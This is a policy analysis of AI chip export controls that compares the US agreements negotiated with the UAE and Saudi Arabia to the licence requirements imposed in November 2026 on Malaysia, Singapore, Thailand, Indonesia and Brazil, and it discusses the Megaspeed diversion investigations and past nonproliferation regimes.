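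Malaysia shows that politics can affect when a country adopts export controls. It had a large export industry and a working civil service in 2004 but did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010. The controls offered it little extra security and might have reduced its trade. A change in leadership and the prospect of political and economic rewards from abroad, especially from the United States, seem to have led it to act. Those who promoted controls in South-East Asia also took care over how they presented them. The Stanley Center said the goal of the controls was to "regulate trade, not prevent it".

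The distinction between inability and unwillingness matters when a supplier decides what to offer. Training helps an official who can't tell a controlled server from an ordinary one, but not a ministry that can tell the difference and values the business more. By 2023 Malaysia ranked 40th, so a state that was slow to adopt a law because it was unwilling can still build a respectable system once it has a reason to.

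### "Undue restrictions"

Developing countries called supplier groups discriminatory long before anyone controlled AI chips. These groups write rules for buyers who have no say in them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing states, argues that its members gave up weapons in return for access to technology, and that a few rich countries then restricted that access.

China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021 with resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, which passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution recognises the right of all states to exchange technology for peaceful purposes and notes with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist. It states that control arrangements should be "transparent and open to participation by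 all States".

Support grew to 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024. The 2024 text is harsher in that it complains of "unilateral coercive measures", but softer in that it no longer asks for the groups to be open to everyone. A fourth version passed in December 2026. China's foreign ministry linked that vote to the widening gap in AI and other technologies and warned against a technological "iron curtain", according to the state news agency Xinhua (Wan and Cao, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*). The ministry wants a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" system of export controls, a phrase from one of its earlier statements.

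Members of the groups reply that controls make trade possible, because a company will more readily sell a sensitive machine to a country whose authorities would stop anyone from re-exporting it to a weapons programme. The lists are public, and any government can adopt them without joining. Some members also cite studies in which countries with export controls trade more in high technology. That correlation is weak evidence, because countries that already trade in such goods have the most reason to adopt controls.

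Some facts complicate each side's argument. Several Western governments answered that the resolution was really about American restrictions on China, and SIPRI agrees that many states see it that way. But Brazil had just chaired two of the supplier groups when it voted in favour in 2024, so it must have known how they work. A conference report from the Pacific Forum (2021) also records growing concern in South-East Asia about a return to Cold War export controls. China, however, belongs to the NSG and was objecting to India's admission five years before it asked the UN for groups that anyone could join.

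These votes are some evidence of how legitimate states consider the controls, but surprisingly weak evidence of whether they comply. South Africa and Kazakhstan have supported every version that SIPRI covers, yet they rank 41st and 43rd in the index. Many other states that voted in favour or abstained use the groups' control lists at home. A government can apparently resent the rule-makers and still license exports competently, perhaps because a reputation for smuggling would damage it and a UN vote does not. A host state that denounces the American chip rules could likewise still comply with them.

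### India's change of position

India is the best single case, because it has been both a target and a critic of these controls and is a member of most of the groups. It refused to sign the NPT on the grounds that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons. After it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, the United States put about 200 Indian organisations on the Entity List.

India behaved very differently under the chemical convention. In 1992 it had declared jointly with Pakistan that neither country had chemical weapons. India then ratified the convention and in 1997 admitted to a stockpile, even though this showed that the declaration had been false. It destroyed the stockpile by 2009 under inspection. India may have complied because the convention's terms were equal, unlike those of the nuclear treaty it had rejected. But it may simply have given up what it could spare, since it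 wanted nuclear weapons to deter China and Pakistan and had much less use for mustard gas.

A bargain eased the nuclear dispute. In 2005 India passed a law against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and agreed with the United States to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones. India promised to put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA safeguards, bring its export controls into line with the NSG's and continue its pause in nuclear testing. In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, which let it import reactor fuel again. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a fourth supplier group, in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018.

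India adopted control lists that others had written once it got fuel, technology and recognition in exchange. This suggests that what the supplier gives (the fourth question) mattered more than who wrote the rules (the first). India became a member later, after changing its laws. Membership has not made it an uncritical supporter of the system. India abstained on the UN resolutions of 2021, 2022 and 2024, and is not in the index's top 50.

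The terms also depended on India's bargaining power. The United States wanted a large democracy as a counterweight to China. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. India had some claim to better treatment, since it had mostly not shared its nuclear technology, while Khan's network had operated from Pakistan. Even so, a smaller country might conclude that suppliers make exceptions for the countries they need.

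### Would they have complied anyway?

States choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to judge a treaty's effect from its members' behaviour. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by signing the NPT, and its later compliance shows only that it was sincere when it signed. The same problem applies when comparing arrangements. More widely shared ones appear to get better results, since the Chemical Weapons Convention led states to destroy their arsenals while Resolution 1540 produced reports, but the comparison doesn't account for states' choices about which treaties to join.

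Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how willing each state was to accept nuclear commitments in general, then comparing members and non-members with similar attitudes. NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is decent evidence that the treaty has some effect, though statistical adjustment can't fully capture a government's private intentions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the treaty combined a say in the text with inspections, technology, and American and Soviet pressure.

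The chemical record has the same weakness. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. The convention added a deadline and foreign inspectors to a decision that Washington had largely made. Syria, the party that most clearly joined under duress, cheated, but this is equally consistent with imposed duties working badly and with Syria wanting the weapons more than other parties did.

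### Plutonium and processors

Chips are in one respect easier to control than plutonium, because they can be counted individually and have serial numbers. The IAEA's inventory calculation therefore has no measurement error when applied to them. An operator that starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 4,000, scraps 500 and ends with 13,400 is missing exactly 100.

The quantities are much less favourable for controlling chips than for controlling plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough to matter, and relatively few plants in the world handle it, whereas millions of chips sit in ordinary commercial buildings. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is about 870 times the number of H100s needed to reach BIS's threshold for a "significant" amount of computing power.

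Chips have a short useful life, which makes them easier to control in some ways and harder in others. The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a safeguards agreement has to last for generations. A smuggled chip is outdated within several years, which limits the damage, and honest operators must keep buying new ones from the supplier. But negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several generations of chips would be released in that time, so a shared scheme for computing power would have to leave technical thresholds to a body that could revise them quickly.

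The biggest difference between chips and nuclear material is that chips can be used remotely. Nobody can use plutonium in a guarded store from another country, but a chip operator could account for every chip while a prohibited tenant used them remotely. Nuclear inspectors also get some warning because ordinary reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, while chips need no such conversion.

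The older bargains also rest on an agreement about what is forbidden. A state that proves its reactor makes electricity has a claim to fuel. The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies based on where they are headquartered, so a Chinese developer of office software can't earn an exemption by opening its code to inspectors to show that its product is harmless. A host state such as Malaysia is in a better position because the United States doesn't object to Malaysian use of the chips. It could offer inspections and customer checks under its own law in return for assured supply, which would be much closer to the bargain that reactor buyers accepted.

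## Negotiated terms in the Gulf, unilateral terms in Southeast Asia

Buyers of nuclear reactors accept inspectors and get fuel and technology in return. In May 2025 the United States began to offer the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia a comparable exchange, with AI chips in place of reactors. In November 2026, without prior notice, it announced new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If recipients respond better to terms they have negotiated, the UAE and Saudi Arabia should respond better than these five countries. The comparison is rough because the United States chose which governments to negotiate with.

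### Three tiers of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set terms for the whole world at once. Companies in the United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely, while buyers in Macau and countries under arms embargoes could get practically none. For each of the roughly 120 countries in between, the Biden administration capped purchases at 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 through 2027. Small orders and sales to some specially authorised operators did not count towards the cap.

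The middle group included Israel, India, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Two European commissioners objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member in the group, also protested. Capping Poland but not Germany was hard to justify given Franck's point about treating like cases alike, since both countries belong to the same alliance and single market. The cap was also easy to get round because goods cross their border without customs checks.

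The rule left governments some room to negotiate their caps, but no say in which countries belonged in which tier. A government in the middle tier could sign an agreement with Washington to double its cap if it brought its export controls and technology security into line with American policy.

American industry was just as unhappy. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main trade group, was "deeply disappointed" by such a large policy change a week before a new president took office. Nvidia called the rule "misguided". Microsoft warned that customers in the middle group would turn to China for AI infrastructure if they couldn't count on American supply.

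Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, defended the rule in April 2025. It argued that the American lead in computing power was worth protecting and that smuggling was already a serious problem. It wanted BIS to tighten the exemption for small orders, because a smuggler could place many of them through different companies. It also asked for more enforcement funding and for agreements between governments that would let countries with secure data centres get more chips. Nvidia ridiculed its examples of smuggling, which included chips hidden in a false pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them.

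On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. One of its stated reasons was that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Objections from governments in the middle group had apparently influenced the decision, or at least given a convenient argument to an administration that already disliked the rule. Because the caps were never enforced, the episode shows how governments react to being ranked, but not whether they would have complied.

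### What the Gulf states promised

President Trump was in Riyadh the day BIS dropped the rule. Since October 2023, American exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so both governments had much to gain from an agreement.

A private deal had already shown what the terms might look like. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. American officials distrusted G42 because of its Chinese suppliers and investments. After consulting both governments, the two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, protect the technology and check its customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in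 London if G42 broke its promises.

Microsoft thus became the enforcer of an obligation that mattered mainly to the American government. It knew G42's systems better than BIS could and had a seat on its board. But it also owned part of G42 and wanted the partnership to succeed, so it had reasons to overlook a breach.

The agreements of 2025 brought in the governments themselves. The table sets out their main terms alongside those of the Microsoft deal.

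| Arrangement | What the recipient side promised | What it was to receive | Chips licensed or delivered by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | Removal of Chinese equipment, security measures, customer checks | $1.5 billion, Microsoft's cloud services and access to chips | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s at Microsoft's UAE sites, and licences for 60,400 more |
| United States and UAE, May 2025 | Closer alignment with US security rules, protection against diversion, matching investment in American data centres | A 5-gigawatt data centre campus and, reportedly, up to 500,000 chips a year | Licence for G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips or their equivalent |
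| United States and Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Protection of American technology, nearly $1 trillion of investment in the United States | Access to American AI systems | Licence for Humain, a state-owned AI company, on the same scale |

The A100 is the generation before the H100 and has a TPP of about 5,000. By that measure, Microsoft's 21,500 equal roughly 6,800 H100s, and the further 60,400 equal about 19,000. Microsoft reported that it had already accumulated the first quantity. BIS had approved the second, as well as the 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. Approval can come long before delivery, as Nvidia's long wait to deliver its licensed H200s to China shows.

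Even so, these quantities are generous by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. A purchase of 35,000 Blackwell chips would exceed that rule's three-year cap for a whole country, since the cap would allow only about 22,600 TPP per chip and Blackwell chips have considerably more. Under the reported terms of the UAE agreement, G42 would get a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year, or 100,000, as many as the most cooperative government in the middle tier could have had in three years.

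American companies would get the other four-fifths of the chips and run them in the UAE. This makes the security terms easier to enforce, because the United States can penalise these companies at home. For most of the chips, the UAE therefore negotiated for foreign-run data centres on its territory.

The two governments announced the outline of the UAE agreement but did not publish the detailed security terms. The White House was more specific about the investment promise, saying the UAE would build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had issued the first licences after the UAE firmed up its investment plans, and that they covered American companies' projects, not G42's. Approval for G42 and Humain came in November, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting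 requirements". G42 says it built its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, to meet them.

The UAE agreement comes closer to a shared obligation than anything the United States has offered Malaysia, because both sides negotiated the terms and the supplier gave something specific in return. It is harder to tell how much the UAE influenced the security conditions. It may have bargained hard over quantities and investment, then accepted whatever BIS required on customer checks.

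### Doubts about the Gulf agreements

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the fear that chips would be smuggled out of the Gulf, arguing that server racks weigh about two tons and that an inspector could simply count them. A few enormous sites are easier to inspect than hundreds of small buyers, but an inspector counting racks would not detect a Chinese company renting the chips from abroad. Critics in Congress worried about such rentals and about G42's earlier dealings with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

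Others objected to building so much computing power in monarchies where the United States has limited influence. Supporters replied that the Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese equipment. Chinese manufacturers were struggling to meet demand at home in 2025, which made this less likely, but the risk would grow as their production improved.

Another criticism is that the American government seems to have withheld licences until it secured investment in American data centres, even though such investment does nothing to prevent diversion. A government that pays for access may comply to protect its money, but it may also conclude that it can negotiate the security conditions by offering more.

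The chip talks also drew allegations of a conflict of interest. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that, while the talks were under way, an Emirati investment firm under Sheikh Tahnoon had used $2 billion of a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was a condition of the other, and the White House denied any conflict. Negotiating a rule with one country can make it more legitimate to that country but less legitimate to others, which may wonder, even if they don't assume the deals were linked, whether they could have got similar terms without a similar transaction.

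### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinate their supply chains for AI, from minerals and chip factories to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Britain and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. The signatories say they will reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, invest together and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't guarantee any signatory a licence or a quantity of chips.

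Signing offered little protection. Singapore signed at the outset, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five. Exporters already needed a licence to send chips to the UAE, so its absence from that list doesn't mean that it got a better deal by joining.

### Malaysia's permits for chips on their way out

Malaysia adopted its own rule sixteen months before the American one. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law, and had to give at least 30 days' notice. The ministry relied on the act's catch-all clause, which covers goods that aren't on the national control list if the exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. It was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

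Malaysia wrote this duty and enforces it in its own courts, but it adopted the duty under pressure from the United States. A Malaysian minister had already said that the United States wanted his country to track every shipment of Nvidia chips. Ten days before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that American officials were drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia was also negotiating for lower tariffs, and in October 2025 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included cooperation on export controls.

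The United States put Malaysia on its list in November 2026 anyway. The permits may have done little to stop smuggling, or they may have worked and BIS gave no credit for them. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that on November 13 the ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether this was legal. The ministry should only have to look for a permit for chips that left openly after July 2025, but it would have to use customs records to reconstruct earlier or misdeclared shipments.

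### The Megaspeed investigations

Many of those questions concern Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company. Ang reports an allegation that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing. If the Chinese companies only rented the chips, the deals may well have been legal at the time.

The official actions so far are these:

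- **2024:** The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export control violations.
- **February 2025:** Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, over suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers.
- **May and June 2025:** American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS agents and Singaporean officers then inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
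- **2026:** Indonesian officials, responding to a request from the FBI, raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks with no AI chips in them.
- **November 2026:** Singapore said that police had found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the server purchases. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. Eleven days later BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List.

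The American part of this account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announces neither charges against Megaspeed nor the result of the 2025 inspection. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), which also quotes Megaspeed's statement that its business is "legitimate and lawful".

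An Entity List decision requires less proof than a conviction. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not say that any diversion had occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to send the companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications.

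Singapore cooperated with the United States on the joint inspection, letting American agents in more than a year before the November rule. In a separate case, it has charged people under its own fraud law. Neither step kept it off the list of five, although BIS may have been reacting to the volume of trade rather than the government's conduct.

### Singapore offers access but not enforcement

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the rule by offering to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said a week later in Canberra, though he did not want companies to use Singapore to get round them. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that the two governments are working on a mechanism for sharing information and letting the United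 States "do its own enforcement".

Singapore can prosecute a buyer that lies to its supplier, but a company that deceives no one and breaks only an American rule has probably committed no offence there. Singapore would help the United States investigate the company and leave the penalty to American authorities.

Inspections in Singapore would also miss most of the chips sold through it. According to 2025 figures in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there. Companies place orders in Singapore, and suppliers send most of the chips straight to other countries. The prime minister said his government lacked full information about where the chips ended up. He said it had asked the United States for help with Megaspeed, but "not all of it was forthcoming."

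American officials may have had good reasons to withhold some of the evidence. They had a criminal investigation to protect, and American law treats export licence data as confidential unless officials decide that releasing it is in the national interest. But Singapore cannot establish who received Megaspeed's chips, or check the documents, if the evidence stays in America.

The United States has since offered Singapore a larger role. On November 17 Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. On December 1 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, praised Singapore's cooperation. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

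Helberg did not say that an operator meeting such a standard would be exempt from the licence requirement or would get its licence sooner. Without either benefit, Singapore would be helping to write an additional duty for its own companies. If BIS accepted the standard in place of some of its licence conditions, Singapore would have gained a real say in the rule after it was made.

### Malaysia asks who is buying the chips

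On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators wanting American chips must comply with American regulations. He was still asking Washington what the regulations meant for licensing and for data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once the United States had officially communicated the requirements. This resembles the situation Chayes and Chayes described, in which a government is willing to comply but doesn't yet know what it has to do.

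The minister then told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. His officials could hardly enforce the rules, he said, "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Malaysia's 2025 permits for AI chips don't supply this information because they apply to chips leaving the country or passing through it, not to chips that a company imports and keeps. Customs codes don't help much either, because they put AI servers in the same broad category as other computers.

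Malaysia could require importers to register, and arguably should have done so in 2025. Registration would take time and cover only newly imported chips. Nvidia and its distributors already have records of what they sold, and BIS can demand them, as it did with Megaspeed. A list would have little downside for the United States, apart from the risk that an official might warn a company under investigation.

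Malaysia is willing to cooperate, but not to exclude China. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he was talking about chip manufacturing, which the November rule on data centres does not cover. His remarks still suggest what Malaysia would refuse in a wider negotiation.

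Anwar said he did not expect the American condition to cause trouble, because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its semiconductor industry. His remark suggests that the government will probably comply, not that it considers the terms fair. Malaysia also has a large industry to protect, with nearly $100 billion invested in its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

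### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that her government was "prepared" for the rule. She said Thailand did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect them. Its police had already carried out the raid for the FBI, which is better evidence of cooperation than its ministers' statements in November.

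Brazil's inclusion surprised people more. President Lula's government was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never explained why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian trading hubs. According to the newsletter, the most likely reason is a data centre project at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, where TikTok is to be the main customer.

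If that is the reason, the rule is poorly targeted. Much of TikTok's computing goes into recommending videos, and BIS excludes commercial recommender systems from its controls on remote access. The separate licence requirement for shipments to Brazil has no such exclusion, so it could affect projects with no Chinese customer, including a supercomputer that the Brazilian government wants to buy. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) mentions the supercomputer along with private data centres. Brazil's government may also struggle to get the country off the list if it doesn't know why it was added.

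### How far the comparison goes

None of the five governments praised the November rule the way Gulf leaders praised their agreements, but none told its companies to ignore it. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all offered to help prevent diversion, and Indonesia had already helped. In their first weeks, the imposed terms drew about as much outward cooperation as the negotiated ones. The governments in the two regions differed more in what they asked for. The Gulf states wanted chips and were ready to pay for them, while Malaysia and Singapore wanted information, clearer rules and continued access, all of which would have made the rule easier to carry out.

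The Gulf's enthusiasm is partly explained by where each country started. The UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed a licence for every large purchase, and BIS was slow to grant them, so the agreements were an improvement. Malaysia had been buying chips without a licence and lost that freedom. A Malaysian minister would probably have disliked the November rule even after months of consultation, and an Emirati one would have liked 35,000 Blackwell chips however they were offered.

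The two groups also differ in how much they can invest. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about three times Malaysia's annual economic output. Malaysia could not have secured the same terms through investment. It might have offered inspections and customer checks under its own law, which would have done more to prevent diversion than investment in the United States, but the United States announced its rule without asking Malaysia.

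The Gulf agreements are also easier to carry out because the governments that made them have close ties to the companies that must comply. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. Malaysia's 117 projects have many owners, some of them foreign. Even if the Malaysian government negotiated an agreement, most of these operators would have its terms imposed on them.

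G42 could replace Chinese suppliers with American ones and be better off, but Malaysia would lose income by turning away Chinese companies, which are major customers of its data centres and investors in its factories. Anwar probably refused more because of that lost income than out of resentment at not being consulted.

None of these statements shows that anyone complied. The allegations about Megaspeed mostly concern conduct before the November rule, so they don't show that the rule failed. The apparent lack of a comparable scandal in the Gulf isn't good evidence of compliance either, because most of the chips promised in 2025 had yet to arrive when the agreements were made, and American companies were to run most of them. Better evidence would be how many operators in each country apply for the licences they need by February 2027, or what inspectors find.

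Singapore could provide a fairer test. If BIS accepted a data centre standard that Singapore had helped to write, the same operators would work first under imposed terms and then under shared ones, with the same wealth and much the same ties to China. Inspectors could compare their findings from before and after the change. The test would require BIS to give up some of its own conditions, and so far only the State Department has extended the invitation.
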